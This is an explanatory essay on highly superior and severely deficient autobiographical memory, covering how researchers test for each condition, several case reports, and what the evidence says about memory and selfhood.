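# Highly superior and severely deficient autobiographical memory as evidence on memory and selfhood

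## The two conditions and what is meant by selfhood

Autobiographical memory is memory of one's own life, including both events one can relive and facts one knows about oneself. Healthy adults differ in how much of it they have, and a few are at the extremes. People with highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM) can recall what they did on most days of their adult lives. People with severely deficient autobiographical memory (SDAM) know the facts of their lives but have never been able to relive past events. Psychologists first described HSAM in 2006 and SDAM in 2015, so the research is recent, and it is based on small numbers of people. Both conditions bear on the much older question of whether being a self depends on remembering one's past, because people with HSAM remember far more of their past than others do, while people with SDAM lack a large part of autobiographical memory.

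An invented example illustrates the difference. A researcher asks two people what they did on 14 March 2006. Ruth, who has HSAM, replies at once that it was a Tuesday, that she returned a pair of boots to a shop in the rain, and that her sister rang during supper to complain about a landlord. Martin, who has SDAM, reasons that he was thirty-one and worked in an insurance office, so he would have caught the ten past eight bus and come home around six. He cannot remember that day itself, or any other day in that office. Most people would do no better than Martin with an ordinary Tuesday that long ago, but they could relive moments from their own wedding. Martin knows the date and town of his wedding and most of the guests, but he cannot relive any of it.

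### One event and three kinds of memory

Suppose a woman broke her wrist at an ice rink when she was nineteen. Her episodic memory is her memory of that particular event at a particular time and place: the Friday evening in December, her friend Hana beside her and the fall near the barrier. Re-experiencing is the sense of living through the event again, such as feeling the cold through her gloves and the lurch as her feet went. The psychologist Endel Tulving called the awareness involved autonoetic consciousness. Her personal semantic memory consists of facts she knows about herself without reliving anything, such as that she once broke her left wrist and no longer skates.

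These do not always occur together. She may remember the fact for decades after she has forgotten the evening itself. She might also list who was there and what happened, much as she could list the cast of a film, with no sense of being back on the ice. This distinction matters for SDAM because people with the condition report difficulty reliving events, while the tests mostly count details.

The line between events and facts is also blurry. *Lifelong impairment in episodic re-experiencing* (Conti, Teghil and colleagues, 2023), a study of an Italian woman with SDAM, distinguishes plain personal facts (being a PhD student) from "experience-near" ones that keep some tie to time and place (having taken the train to the same department every day since 2022). A person who relives nothing could still have plenty of experience-near knowledge, and a listener could easily mistake it for recollection.

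### How researchers identify HSAM

HSAM, formerly called hyperthymesia, is the ability to recall dated personal events from most days of one's life without memory techniques. Memory athletes, by contrast, use techniques such as imagining the items they want to remember placed along a route. An exceptional memory for other things does not imply HSAM. LePort, Mattfeld and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral and neuroanatomical investigation of Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, mention the mnemonist S., who described living his personal life "as in a haze".

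Most later studies have used the screening procedure in that paper. People who believed they had HSAM contacted the laboratory at the University of California, Irvine, and took the Public Events Quiz by telephone. For fifteen of its thirty questions, a tester names a public event from the person's lifetime, such as Jimmy Carter's Nobel Peace Prize, and the person gives the date. For the other fifteen, the tester gives a date and the person names the event. Every answer should also include the day of the week. Each correct element earns a point, up to 88, and anyone who scores 50% or more goes on to the 10 Dates Quiz.

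For the 10 Dates Quiz, a computer picks ten random dates between when the person was fifteen and the day of testing. For each date, the person gives the day of the week, a verifiable public event from within a month of the date, and something they did. Each answer is worth one point, for a total of thirty, and a person who scores at least 65% qualifies as having HSAM.

Of the 115 people who came forward, about 40 passed the Public Events Quiz. Thirty-six of them took the 10 Dates Quiz and 31 passed. The team then brought eleven into the laboratory. On the Public Events Quiz those eleven had averaged 56.5%, so even they missed a good deal, but thirty controls of similar age and sex averaged 12.9%. The 10 Dates Quiz separated the groups more sharply:

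| 10 Dates Quiz | Eleven people with HSAM | Thirteen controls |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the week | 97% | 14.6% |
| Public event | 87% | 1.5% |
| Personal event | 71% | 8.5% |
| Total | 85% | 8.2% |

The controls' 14.6% for weekdays is about what guessing would produce, at one chance in seven.

Many of the 115 scored no better than controls, although all of them had thought their memory exceptional. Sincere self-report is evidently a poor guide to exceptional memory, which matters for SDAM because researchers have to rely on self-report more there.

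Somebody could pass the test without recalling anything personal, because getting every weekday and every public event right earns 20 points out of 30, or 67%. Testers also award the point for a personal event without checking it. LePort and colleagues made up for this in the laboratory by comparing what people recalled about set events with college transcripts, photographs and diaries. Skill at calculating weekdays probably does not explain these scores, though it could also earn points. Ten of the eleven people struggled with dates outside their own lifetimes, or could not do them at all, whereas a practised calendar calculator would have had no such trouble.

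The Public Events Quiz also favours people who follow American news. UC Irvine's Center for the Neurobiology of Learning and Memory, where the work began, now acknowledges that such tests depend heavily on expertise and age and carry a strong cultural bias, and researchers at the university are developing replacements. Other groups have adapted the procedure. *Exploring Inhibitory Control Processes in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (Talbot, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage version in which a questionnaire comes before the two quizzes. Children need a different test because they have few years of public events to draw on. *Scientists had never seen this extremely rare memory condition in a child* (Dolan, 2026) reports that an Italian team built a personal quiz for a thirteen-year-old boy from his school register, family holiday photographs and his own interests.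 He scored 96.3%, while the comparison children averaged 19.6%.

Janet Wilson of UC Irvine reported in 2012 that staff there had assessed more than 500 people for HSAM and confirmed 33, with another 37 as strong candidates. The Center's figure is now over 50. Talbot, Convertino and colleagues (2024), in the systematic review *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, put the number at almost a hundred since the first case. Adding up published samples would give too high a total, because some people seem to have taken part in several studies. These figures cover only people who heard about the research, recognised themselves in it and got in touch, so they don't show how common HSAM is in the population.

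### How researchers identify SDAM

SDAM is a lifelong inability to re-experience one's past in an otherwise healthy person. Palombo and colleagues (2015) named the condition in *Severely deficient autobiographical memory (SDAM) in healthy adults*. Brian Levine, the Toronto psychologist whose group did the work, said in the University of Toronto's *Living in the third person*, "It's as if their past was experienced in the third person". "Lifelong" is an important part of the definition. Susie McKinnon, the first person researchers identified with SDAM, did not lose this ability but never had it, as WIRED's *The Strange Case of the Woman Who Can't Remember Her Past* (2016) points out. SDAM overlaps with aphantasia, the absence or near absence of voluntary mental imagery, but they are not the same condition. *The role of subjective interoception in autobiographical deficits in aphantasia* (2025)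 links aphantasia to less detailed recall of personal events.

The 10 Dates Quiz, which asks about random dates, is not useful for identifying SDAM because ordinary people score only about 8% on it, which leaves almost no room for a lower score. Researchers instead start from what the person reports, rule out other explanations, and then interview the person about particular events. Conti and colleagues studied a woman they call DR, who approached them in 2017 with a lifelong difficulty in recalling events. They tested her attention and her memory for newly learned material, assessed her for psychiatric illness in a clinical interview, scanned her brain for damage, and later gave her the Autobiographical Interview. Because no Italian norms existed for that interview, they recruited seven women of similar age and education for comparison.

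Clinicians work in much the same way. Salim, Dickson and Collings (2026), in *Fragments of Self*, describe a sixty-year-old veteran at a memory clinic who scored 95 out of 100 on a standard cognitive examination, which was evidence against dementia. His deficit affected every stage of his life, which made dissociative amnesia (memory loss with a psychological cause) unlikely, and he had no symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The diagnosis of SDAM rested on ruling out these alternatives and on an interview in which he filled the gaps in his memory with general facts.

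There is no dependable estimate of how common SDAM is. Salim and colleagues note that the literature contains only a few cases and presume that clinicians under-recognise it. This seems plausible. DR holds a master's degree and manages her work and social life without help, and the veteran came to the clinic only after conflicts with people around him made him anxious about dementia. Somebody who has never relived an event has no loss to report, and may well take other people's talk of reliving as a figure of speech. But a survey that relied on self-report could also overcount SDAM. If most people who volunteer for HSAM research misjudge their own memory, some of those who recognise themselves in a description of SDAM probably do too.

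### Scoring the Autobiographical Interview

Levine's group at Baycrest, a research hospital in Toronto, developed the Autobiographical Interview with the psychologist Morris Moscovitch to measure episodic and semantic memory separately within a single recollection. In the version Conti and colleagues used, the person chooses one specific event from each of five periods: childhood, adolescence, early adulthood, later adulthood and the past year. The person first talks without interruption for up to five minutes. The interviewer then uses general prompts to encourage the person to say more, and finally asks set questions about what happened, when, where, and what the person sensed, thought or felt.

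Scorers divide the transcript into internal details, which belong to the specific event, and external details, which are general facts, events that went on over a long period, repetitions, and remarks about the telling. Dividing the number of internal details by the total number of details gives a score that does not rise simply because someone talks more.

Here is an invented passage about the ice rink:

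> It was a Friday in December. Hana and I went to the rink after work. I fell near the barrier and heard my wrist crack, and mostly I felt embarrassed. I used to skate every winter. Hana was always better at it than me. I can't remember how we got to the hospital.

| Type of detail | In the passage | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Friday; December; after work | 3 | |
| Happenings and people | Hana came; the fall | 2 | |
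| Place | the rink; near the barrier | 2 | |
| Sensation | the crack | 1 | |
| Feeling | embarrassment | 1 | |
| Repeated events | skating every winter | | 1 |
| General fact | Hana was the better skater | | 1 |
| Remark about memory | the journey to the hospital | | 1 |
| Total | | 9 | 3 |

The ratio is 9 divided by 12, or 0.75. A person with SDAM might tell the same story with two internal details and six external ones, for a ratio of 0.25.

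The result depends on how finely the scorer divides the text into details. LePort, Stark and colleagues (2016), in *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, split a short sentence about taking a brother to the dentist in the morning into three details, and the table does the same. A scorer who counted whole clauses would find five internal details and three external ones in the rink passage, and the ratio would drop to 0.63. So a score means little unless it is compared with the scores that the same people gave controls using the same rules. LePort, Stark and colleagues had two scorers work separately and required close agreement between them.

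The ratio also doesn't show how many details a person recalled, since three internal details and one external detail would give 0.75 as well, so many studies report the raw count too. The thirteen-year-old with HSAM, whom the researchers interviewed again at fifteen, averaged 49 internal details per memory, while according to Dolan his peers usually produce fewer than 35.

The more serious limit is that a person can report internal details without re-experiencing the event. Conti and colleagues treat these details as a reflection of re-experiencing, which is usually reasonable. But if Hana had told the woman about the barrier and the crack, and the woman had repeated them as her own memories, the transcript would look the same. A normal score therefore does not prove that the person relived anything, though a low score is decent evidence that something is missing.

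### One continuum or two syndromes

Palombo, Sheldon and Levine (2018), in *Individual Differences in Autobiographical Memory*, call HSAM and SDAM syndromes, but also place them at the extremes of a single dimension of remembering that includes less extreme differences among healthy people. Placing them on one dimension is the usual position, though it is more a working assumption than a finding. Conti and colleagues speak of a continuum, and Salim and colleagues of a spectrum. In a 2015 passage quoted by the British Psychological Society, Palombo and colleagues left open whether SDAM is one end of a continuum or "qualitatively set apart from the normal distribution of mnemonic capacities".

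Pierce (2025), in *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory as Reminiscence*, holds that remembering in HSAM differs from ordinary reminiscence in quantity, not quality. One possible objection is that the scores of 115 people claiming HSAM on the Public Events Quiz fell into two clusters with a gap between them, which LePort and colleagues took as a sign of two populations. But the 115 were not a sample of the public, which weakens this evidence. A call for people with extraordinary memories will attract some who have them and some who mistakenly think they do, so two clusters would appear even if memory in the general population varied smoothly from poor to superb.

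Researchers define HSAM by dated recall and SDAM by reliving, which is a harder problem for the idea that the two are ends of a single dimension. Talbot, Convertino and colleagues describe a woman with HSAM, RS, who passed both date quizzes but whose free recall on the Autobiographical Interview was no better than that of controls. If HSAM and SDAM were the top and bottom of one scale, she should have recalled more than they did. One case is weak evidence, but it fits the suggestion by Talbot, Gatti and colleagues that HSAM may contain subtypes with different mechanisms, some tied to obsessive-compulsive symptoms and some not. To settle the matter, researchers would need to measure both dated recall and reliving in a large sample not selected for memory. Until someone does that, the continuum remains the better default.

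### Four meanings of selfhood

Memory researchers often write as if memory's importance to the self were obvious. Conti and colleagues write that autobiographical memory maintains "the continuity of the self over time", and *Autobiographical memory*, an editorial in *Neuropsychologia*, states that the experiences we keep in memory "define who we are". Such claims can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

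Numerical identity means being one and the same individual at two times. Martin and the bridegroom in his wedding photographs are numerically identical if they are one man, whatever he feels when he looks at them. A memory test alone cannot establish numerical identity. Relevant observations include the history of a person's body and how much of their memory and character persists over time, but which of these counts depends on a theory of what makes someone the same person. SDAM can provide a test case for any theory that requires a person to remember their past from the inside.

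Martin might know perfectly well that he was the bridegroom and still lack felt continuity, the sense that he and the bridegroom are the same person. The evidence for felt continuity comes mostly from what people report in interviews, on rating scales, and when they look at old photographs of themselves. According to *Subjective Time in Dementia*, a review, researchers often regard the ability to revisit defining events as a prototypical expression of the self. If felt continuity requires re-experiencing past events, people with SDAM should report much less of it than controls do. Finding that they report about as much would be strong evidence against this idea.

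A person's self-concept is what they believe about their own traits, roles and values. Someone could believe "I am shy", for example, without recalling any particular occasion when they were shy. Psychologists can test whether such judgements are stable by asking for them twice, some months apart, and whether they are accurate by asking a spouse or friend to rate the same traits. If people who do not relive past events made stable and accurate judgements, that would suggest that personal semantic memory is enough for a self-concept.

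Narrative identity is the story by which a person connects the events of their life. Researchers can ask people for this story and examine whether it is coherent, whether it contains particular scenes or only summaries, and how the teller interprets the turning points. They also collect self-defining memories, which *What effort is required in retrieving self-defining memories?* describes as vivid and emotionally intense, with many coming from between the ages of ten and thirty. A person with SDAM could assemble a life story from facts, photographs and what relatives have told them, and a researcher would want to know how it differs from a story told from recollection. With HSAM, a researcher would look at which events the person selects, since Ruth can recall her boots and her sister's landlord as readily as her wedding, and a story has to leave out most of what she remembers.

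## People who remember almost every day: case reports and their own accounts

### Jill Price, first known as AJ

In 2000 a thirty-four-year-old Californian named Jill Price emailed James McGaugh, a memory researcher at the University of California, Irvine, to ask for help. She wrote that since she was eleven she had been able to say what day of the week a date fell on and what she had been doing that day. When she saw a date on television, she went back to that day in her mind, whether or not she wanted to. According to the extract in Pierce, most people called this a gift, "but I call it a burden", and she ran her whole life through her head every day. McGaugh, Elizabeth Parker and Larry Cahill tested her over several years and published her case in 2006 under the initials AJ. She made her identity public in a 2008 memoir.

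McGaugh was sceptical at first and couldn't immediately check what Price said about her own life, so he began with public events. In *The Discovery of Super Memories*, he describes questioning her from a book of daily news at their first meeting. She knew that Elvis Presley had died on 16 August 1977, answered every other question correctly, and caught an error in the book's date for the start of the Iran hostage crisis. She also knew that Bing Crosby had died on 14 October 1977, and said she had heard it on the car radio at the age of eleven, while her mother was driving her to a soccer game. Only Price could vouch for the car ride, and most HSAM cases similarly mix checked dates with unchecked scenes.

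In 2003 the researchers asked Price for the date of every Easter since 1980 and what she had done on each one. The test was hard because Easter's date can move by almost five weeks, knowing weekdays doesn't help when the answer is always a Sunday, and Price is Jewish. In ten minutes she got 23 of the 24 dates right and missed the other by two days. The researchers repeated the test without warning two years later, and she got all 24 right. (McGaugh gives the first result as 23 Easters with one error. He dates that session to March 2003, so the difference may be whether he counted that year's Easter, which was still a month away.) The personal events she recalled were mostly small. Yong (2013), in *People With Super Memories Still Prone to Misinformation*, mentions spaghetti for dinner in 1993 and rain in 1995.

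Price listed largely the same personal events both times. That makes her account stable, but not necessarily accurate, since she could have been remembering her earlier answers the second time. Her diaries are better evidence. The researchers asked her what had happened on randomly chosen dates, and her answers matched what she had written at the time. Someone who studied their diaries could do just as well, though, and the researchers had only Price's word that she almost never reread hers. Three years into the research, they also tested her memory without relying on the diaries, by asking for the dates of all their previous sessions. She gave them quickly and correctly, which none of the researchers could have done.

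Pierce quotes in full one of her answers, about 27 April 1994. She said that it was a Wednesday and that she was in Florida. She had flown there on the Monday to say goodbye to her grandmother, who the family thought was dying but who survived. Her parents had gone to a wedding in New York, and Richard Nixon had died that weekend. Very little of this is about the 27th itself. She seems to have placed the day within a series of journeys and news events, which is perhaps closer to how other people remember an eventful week than "remembering every day" suggests.

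She did not remember everything well. Her IQ was in the normal range, she described herself as an average pupil who was poor at rote learning, and she did worse than average on word lists, which she had to organise herself. She also did poorly on tests of forming concepts and reasoning abstractly, and tended to persist with a response that no longer worked. McGaugh notes that she has trouble remembering which key fits which lock, and that she makes to-do lists.

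Price's weak abstract reasoning may have had nothing to do with her strong memory, though Jorge Luis Borges connected the two traits in his story about Funes, a man who remembers every leaf and can hardly think. There is some evidence that vivid imagery can interfere with reasoning. In *You Must Remember This*, published in The American Scholar, the writer Jonathan Weiner describes how he and his brother, who has little mental imagery, took a set of tests from Brian Levine. They did equally well on puzzles about which of several animals was smarter, but Weiner was slower when asked which was cleaner, apparently because he stopped to picture the animals. However, Weiner does not have HSAM, and a delay on one puzzle is much less serious than Price's difficulties.

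### Burden and comfort

Price told the researchers that her memory was "like a running movie that never stops". She also compared it to a split screen. While she talked to them, she was also thinking about 17 December 1982, a Friday. One memory would set off another, and then another. The 2006 paper called her "both the warden and the prisoner of her memories", and Nautilus' *Why This 17-Year-Old Girl Can't Forget* (2025) quotes her as saying, "My memory has ruled my life."

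The same memories also gave her structure and comfort. She traced her ability partly to her family's move from New Jersey to California when she was eleven. After the move, she often went back over her life in the old house, apparently at first to hold on to the home she had lost. She kept diaries because she had noticed that writing down a day's events helped stop them from intruding later.

Since Price kept diaries, she may simply have rehearsed her life more than other people do. Dutton (2018), in *'She's afflicted by these memories… they flood her'*, put this to the Cambridge memory researcher Michael Anderson. Anderson thought she might have developed ways of remembering and not be extraordinary, but he leaned against this because her memories seem to come with very little effort. However, decades of rehearsal might also make recall effortless.

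Price's distress is hard to interpret as well. The review by Talbot, Convertino and colleagues lists anxiety medication, earlier periods of depression, phobias and a need for order in her clinical profile. Anxious people with ordinary memories also go over old events against their will. Her memory may have made her anxious, or her anxiety may have made an unusual memory hard to live with, and we can't tell which from her case.

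The publisher's description of Price's memoir, *The Woman Who Can't Forget* (2008), compares her memories to home movies that play backward and forward through the years. It presents the book as her attempt to come to terms with a condition that nobody, including her, had understood. It also contrasts her with most people, who forget a good deal and shape the rest into a changing life story. By this account, Price had plenty of material for a life story but couldn't rely on forgetting to help her shape it.

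### Other cases and how well researchers checked them

Brandon Ally's team carried out what is probably the most thorough check of anyone's everyday recall, testing HK, a blind 20-year-old man. *Total recall* (Jarrett, 2012) describes how the team chose four dates from each year since HK's first memory, at age three and a half, for a total of 80. For each date they collected at least three facts from his family, his medical records and historical records for his Nashville neighbourhood. They then asked HK what had happened and compared his answers with these facts. His accuracy rose steeply for events between the ages of nine and twelve, reaching nearly 90% for events when he was eleven and close to 100% after that. When the team asked about some of the dates again in a second session, his answers were entirely consistent.

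HK's memory changed at about the same age as Price's. She remembers many days from the age of eleven and every day from fourteen. Her move to California could explain the change in her case, but the report on HK gives no such explanation for his. His case also shows that HSAM does not require sight, although he says his memories are rich in sensory detail.

GC, an Italian man, answered a public notice seeking people with HSAM. At seventy-five he took two tests, one on 18 random dates from his own life and one on public events, and scored close to the average of a group with HSAM whose mean age was about thirty-two. At eighty he did slightly worse on the first test and slightly better on the second. Pierce takes this as evidence that, at least in one person, HSAM can persist without the usual decline with age. GC also scored in the normal range for obsessive-compulsive behaviour, unlike Price,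 who had obsessive tendencies. In *Brain activation in HSAM*, Mazzoni and colleagues (2020) studied another person with no sign of obsessive-compulsive disorder, a twenty-year-old student. Obsessiveness therefore can't be necessary for HSAM, though it may still be more common in people with HSAM, which group studies would have to test.

MM, aged sixty-three, is a more doubtful case. In *Neuropsychological investigation of "the amazing memory man"*, Brandt and Bakker (2018) found that he had exceptional memory for historical dates, sports statistics, popular culture and his own life, but average intellect and ability to learn new material. Yet he could not recall highly specific details of days in his adult life, the ability by which most researchers define HSAM. He may have an extraordinary memory for facts, including some about himself, in which case he is better evidence about personal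 semantic memory than about memory for events.

A much older case appeared in 1871, when W. D. Henkle published an account of Daniel McCartney, an American born in 1817, whom he had questioned about some thirty dates. McCartney said that 9 August 1854 was a Wednesday, that the weather was very dry, and that he had helped to take up a neighbour's oats. He said that 15 March 1840 was a Sunday and that his family's boys had helped to drive home a cow with a young calf. Both weekdays are correct. But Henkle had no way to check the farm events, and McCartney could conceivably have calculated the weekdays, so the case is suggestive at best. It does show that someone reported this kind of memory long before television programmes about HSAM could have given people the idea.

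### Whether people can control the memories

TL, a seventeen-year-old French girl whose case appeared in 2025, says that she retrieves her memories deliberately, whereas Price could not keep hers out. The Paris Brain Institute's *Mental Time Travel* (2025) describes how TL keeps her memories in binders, arranged by theme and date, in what she calls the white room, an imagined room with a very low ceiling. She looks through the binders to find episodes about her family, holidays or friends. She keeps what she learns at school separately, in her "black memory", and it has no particular emotional meaning.

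She deals with painful feelings in the same way. She keeps the memory of her grandfather's death in a chest inside the white room. She goes to a room of pack ice to calm her anger and to another room to think about problems. A room full of soldiers appeared when her father left home to join the army.

This arrangement resembles the memory palaces that memory athletes use, which raises the question of whether TL has HSAM, since the definition excludes memory techniques. She says the room with the soldiers simply appeared, which suggests that she does not build all of it deliberately. A more serious difficulty is that nobody else can observe the white room. Valentina La Corte and Laurent Cohen, who studied her, tested how easily and richly she revisits past events, and she did exceptionally well. These tests do not establish whether the events happened as she described them, and the institute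 acknowledges that researchers lack robust tools for verifying such memories, especially distant ones. The evidence for TL's vivid reliving is therefore stronger than the evidence for her accuracy, while the reverse is true for GC.

HK had reported some control over his memories before Nautilus presented TL as an exception to a condition that people "almost uniformly" find distressing. News, smells, sounds and emotions set off his memories, and on most days he wakes up thinking about what he did on that date in earlier years. Bad memories come to him as often as good ones, but he says he can choose to concentrate on the good ones. He seems able to choose what to do with a memory but not which memories come to mind, while Price described having neither kind of control.

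Talbot, Gatti and colleagues proposed that people with HSAM are unusually good at keeping unwanted material out of mind, an ability called inhibition, and that this protects them from a constant flood of memories. This fits TL and perhaps HK, but not Price, who did experience such a flood and whose test results suggested weak inhibition.

The woman described in *A case of Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (Cleary, Okada and colleagues, 2026) is more like Price. On an inventory of how often memories come to mind unprompted, she scored two standard deviations above the average from earlier research, but her results on standard memory tests were unremarkable. Cleary and colleagues suggest that this unprompted recall strengthens the memories, much as deliberate revision would.

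That is plausible, but the cause could run the other way, because a person with more memories has more that can intrude. Also, if scores follow a bell curve, roughly one person in forty would have a score this high or higher, and HSAM is very unlikely to be that common. Frequent involuntary memories may contribute to the condition, but they can't produce it on their own.

### Rebecca Sharrock's account of daily life

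Rebecca Sharrock, an Australian woman whom UC Irvine tested and accepted as having HSAM, told Dutton that she can remember what happened on every date since 1 January 2004, when she got her first calendar. She recalled that 23 May 2006 was a Tuesday, that the news was still full of two miners rescued a fortnight earlier, and that she had art, history and English at school. Tuesday was her least favourite school day, and she used to dread it on Monday nights.

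She also describes her first birthday, including an itchy satin dress, a candle she put her finger in, and a Minnie Mouse toy whose smile frightened her. This account deserves much more caution, because adults ordinarily remember nothing from their first two or three years, and a family story or photograph could have supplied everything in the scene. People with HSAM are as open to false memories as anyone else. Passing the university's tests is good evidence that she can recall dates from her later life, but not that a memory from the age of one is real.

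She says that when she relives a bad experience, she feels the same emotions again. If she was unhappy as a small child, she feels a small child's unhappiness while reasoning as an adult, and the mismatch leaves her confused and anxious. Memories come in flashes in the dark and in silence and keep her awake, so she goes to sleep with some light on and the radio or television playing. She finds planning difficult because she feels "more connected to my past than my future", though she has learned techniques that help.

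She also finds the condition useful. She memorises scripts for public talks in case she gets tongue-tied, and says she knows the Harry Potter books word for word after reading them several times. Her favourite part of having HSAM is contributing to research.

### Work, relationships and old grievances

Talbot, Convertino and colleagues observed that, in the studies that reported occupations, no participant with HSAM was consistently employed. However, their examples are MM, who could not work because of a disability, AJ, whom they list as a mother, and a twenty-year-old student. They caution in a footnote to their review that people whose occupations go unmentioned are not necessarily unemployed, and add that news reports describe people with HSAM in a range of professions. Price (AJ) was working as an administrator at an elementary school by the time her memoir appeared.

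McGaugh's impression, by contrast, is that most people with HSAM lead active professional and social lives. He names the actress Marilu Henner, the violinist Louise Owen, the radio announcer Brad Williams and the television producer Robert Petrella. He doesn't think their memories give them an advantage over colleagues. Petrella used his to write "The Book of Bob", which lists the best thing that had happened to him on each date of the year, but he did this for his own amusement. Michael Yassa, who directs the Irvine centre, told Dutton that most of his participants regard HSAM as a blessing that helps them in everyday dealings with people.

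Price wrote in her letter that some people called her the human calendar, some ran out of the room in fear, and many threw dates at her to try to catch her out. The Australian website Mamamia reported that, at about fifty, she told the radio programme *This American Life* she was still angry about things from long ago. Mamamia summarised this by saying she could forgive but not forget.

Price's resentment can't safely be attributed to her memory, because many people with ordinary memories hold grudges for decades and no one has compared how long people with and without HSAM stay angry about similar events. Sharrock's account does suggest how HSAM might prolong anger. If an old emotion returns at full strength, an insult from decades ago could hurt as much as a recent one, whereas most people would remember being angry without feeling it again.

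There is even less evidence about grief. TL's image of the chest suggests that someone can remember a death in detail without constantly thinking about it. But she was only seventeen, and her case doesn't show how someone with HSAM copes over many years with the loss of a partner or a child.

### How they describe themselves

These reports contain a few remarks relevant to felt continuity and narrative identity, but almost nothing on self-concept. None of them directly addresses whether HSAM gives a person a stronger sense of being the same person over time.

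Sharrock comes closest to describing felt continuity. She has the frightened child's emotions again and treats them as her own, but she is also aware of being an adult having a child's feelings, which disturbs her. Reliving the past very intensely evidently does not have to make a person feel more at one with their earlier self, and it might even make the distance more obvious.

HK sees about 90% of his memories through his own eyes, compared with roughly 66% for people in general. TL moves between taking part in a scene and watching it from outside. This difference does not mean that HK feels more continuous with his past than TL does, because someone can watch their younger self from across the room and have no doubt about who it is.

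Sharrock, Petrella and TL arrange their memories very differently. When Dutton spoke to her, Sharrock had been writing an autobiography for six months, one year of her life at a time, and had reached the seventeenth. Petrella arranged events by calendar date and kept only the best one for each. TL files memories by theme as well as by date. This bears on narrative identity because the memories do not seem to determine the form of the story. All three had to impose an order themselves, as people with far fewer memories also do.

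### Who gets into the case reports

Price wrote to McGaugh because she was suffering, but most of the later volunteers came forward because of publicity about her. After National Public Radio covered her case in April 2006, more people got in touch, and the Irvine team confirmed five of them. Those five appeared on the television programme *60 Minutes* in December 2010, and many hundreds of emails followed within days. People who want help and people who enjoy showing what they can do both have a reason to write in. Some of the best-known cases are entertainers. They were already used to appearing in public, and their success may reflect the kind of person who agrees to be on television.

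People who are neither troubled by their memory nor especially proud of it have much less reason to write. They may not know it is unusual. Sharrock was twenty-one when she and her parents saw a programme about HSAM. She was puzzled that the reporters found it amazing, because she had assumed everybody remembered like that. Yassa suspects that many others still assume this, and that HSAM is more common than the number of confirmed cases suggests.

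Researchers then choose which people to write about. HK is blind, GC was the oldest person identified with HSAM, and the boy Dolan described was the first child. MM's memory covered an unusual range of subjects, and TL pictures her memories stored in a white room. Each report was worth publishing partly because the person differed from those in earlier reports, so an average of these cases would not describe a typical person with HSAM.

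This probably explains why Nautilus and McGaugh reached opposite conclusions about whether HSAM is distressing. Price's story dominates the published case histories and the press, while McGaugh and Yassa were describing volunteers they had met in the laboratory, who had to be well and willing enough to take part in research. McGaugh and Yassa had met far more people with HSAM, so their impression deserves more weight, but neither group can show what proportion of people with HSAM are unhappy about it. Yassa told Dutton that he hoped to find the money to screen thousands of people and approach those with HSAM himself, instead of waiting for them to write.

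## People who cannot relive their past: case reports and their own accounts

### Susie McKinnon

Around 1977, a friend who was training as a physician's assistant asked Susie McKinnon, then in her early twenties, to try out a memory quiz. McKinnon found the questions about her childhood strange, because she thought nobody remembered such things. According to Global News' *Living with SDAM means living without memories*, the friend had devised the quiz to detect early dementia, and found McKinnon's answers so unusual that McKinnon began asking other people whether they really remembered their pasts. She was astonished when they said they did. She had assumed that everyone, like her, took a family story or a photograph, added some details and repeated the result until it seemed true.

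She looked for an explanation on and off for years, but the people she read about had lost their memories through illness or injury, and she had not lost anything. In 2004 she read a profile of Endel Tulving that mentioned his prediction that researchers would soon find healthy, intelligent people who "know but do not remember". Two years later she emailed Brian Levine, who had worked with Tulving, to say that she might be one of them. She was fifty-two and described herself as "extremely stable", with a satisfying life and a good sense of humour. She told Global News that she hadn't started with Tulving for the same reason that someone with interesting dreams in Freud's time would have tried one of his colleagues first, to find out whether they were crazy.

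Levine's team collected stories about McKinnon from her husband Eric Green, a close friend, her mother and her brother, and then asked her about the events. One, according to WIRED, was a high-school production of *The Sound of Music* she had taken part in. She recalled nothing of it, even when the interviewers asked about objects she might have seen. Getting the stories from other people was a sensible precaution, because McKinnon could have chosen ones she had practised. But other people can confirm only that an event happened, not what it is like for her to think about it.

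Erika Hayasaki, who wrote the WIRED profile, visited McKinnon, then about sixty, at her home in Olympia, Washington. McKinnon worked for the state as a retirement specialist, sang in a choral ensemble and went on Caribbean cruises with Green. She could not remember any of the cruises, though the house was full of souvenirs from them.

### The other cases

The three people in the 2015 paper by Palombo and colleagues were AA, a married woman of fifty-two, BB, a single man of forty, and CC, a man of forty-nine who lived with his partner. Jarrett (2015), in *Some perfectly healthy people can't remember their own lives*, notes that all three had jobs and became fully aware of the problem in their late teens or early adulthood. A psychologist's summary, *Is episodic memory a (narrow) cognitive ability?* (2016), adds that their IQs were above 110 and that one had a PhD. (Papers on HSAM also describe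 someone they call BB, who is a different person.)

AA is almost certainly McKinnon, since the other two cases were men and her age matches. One of the men appears to be the physicist Nicholas Watkins. In *(A)phantasia and SDAM*, a set of slides for a conference talk, Watkins (2016) describes going to Toronto in 2011 and refers to "our intact recognition" when presenting the results of the three cases. McKinnon's interviews and Watkins's writing therefore add detail about people the laboratory had already studied, but no new cases.

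Watkins traces his discovery to a column in the *Independent on Sunday* of 7 December 1997. The columnist described the past coming back to him through several senses, and Watkins realised that this never happened to him and that he did not see pictures in his head either. The first useful sources he found were from the late nineteenth century, including Francis Galton's 1880 report that most of the scientists he first asked protested that they knew nothing of mental imagery. Watkins eventually found Tulving's prediction, as McKinnon had. *(A)phantasia and severely deficient autobiographical memory* (Watkins, 2018), published in *Cortex*, combines his story with a history of imagery in mathematics and physics. According to his slides, about twenty years of searching gave him, among other things, evidence that his SDAM is real "but limited in its scope".

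Conti and colleagues studied DR, a fifty-three-year-old Italian woman with satisfying relationships and an active life. She reported problems beyond those in the definition of SDAM, including trouble remembering public events and slow learning, though she could learn sequences of dance movements. Her memory problems may be somewhat broader than McKinnon's.

The veteran in the report by Salim and colleagues had the most difficulty remembering the oldest events. A brain scan showed what was probably an air-gun pellet lodged beneath his right eye socket, and he had no memory of how it got there. This lapse is hard to interpret without knowing how old he was when he was injured, since most people would have forgotten an accident in infancy.

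Two writers have described similar experiences at length. Marco Giancotti writes in *I Do Not Remember My Life and It's Fine* that he recognised himself in the published definition and thinks he has SDAM "or something closely resembling it". In *Severely Deficient Autobiographical Memory (SDAM)*, Sadie Dingfelder describes her own memory through questions and answers for other people who suspect they have the condition. These accounts are useful for understanding daily life, but they are weaker evidence about SDAM itself than the laboratory cases.

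### How they know what happened

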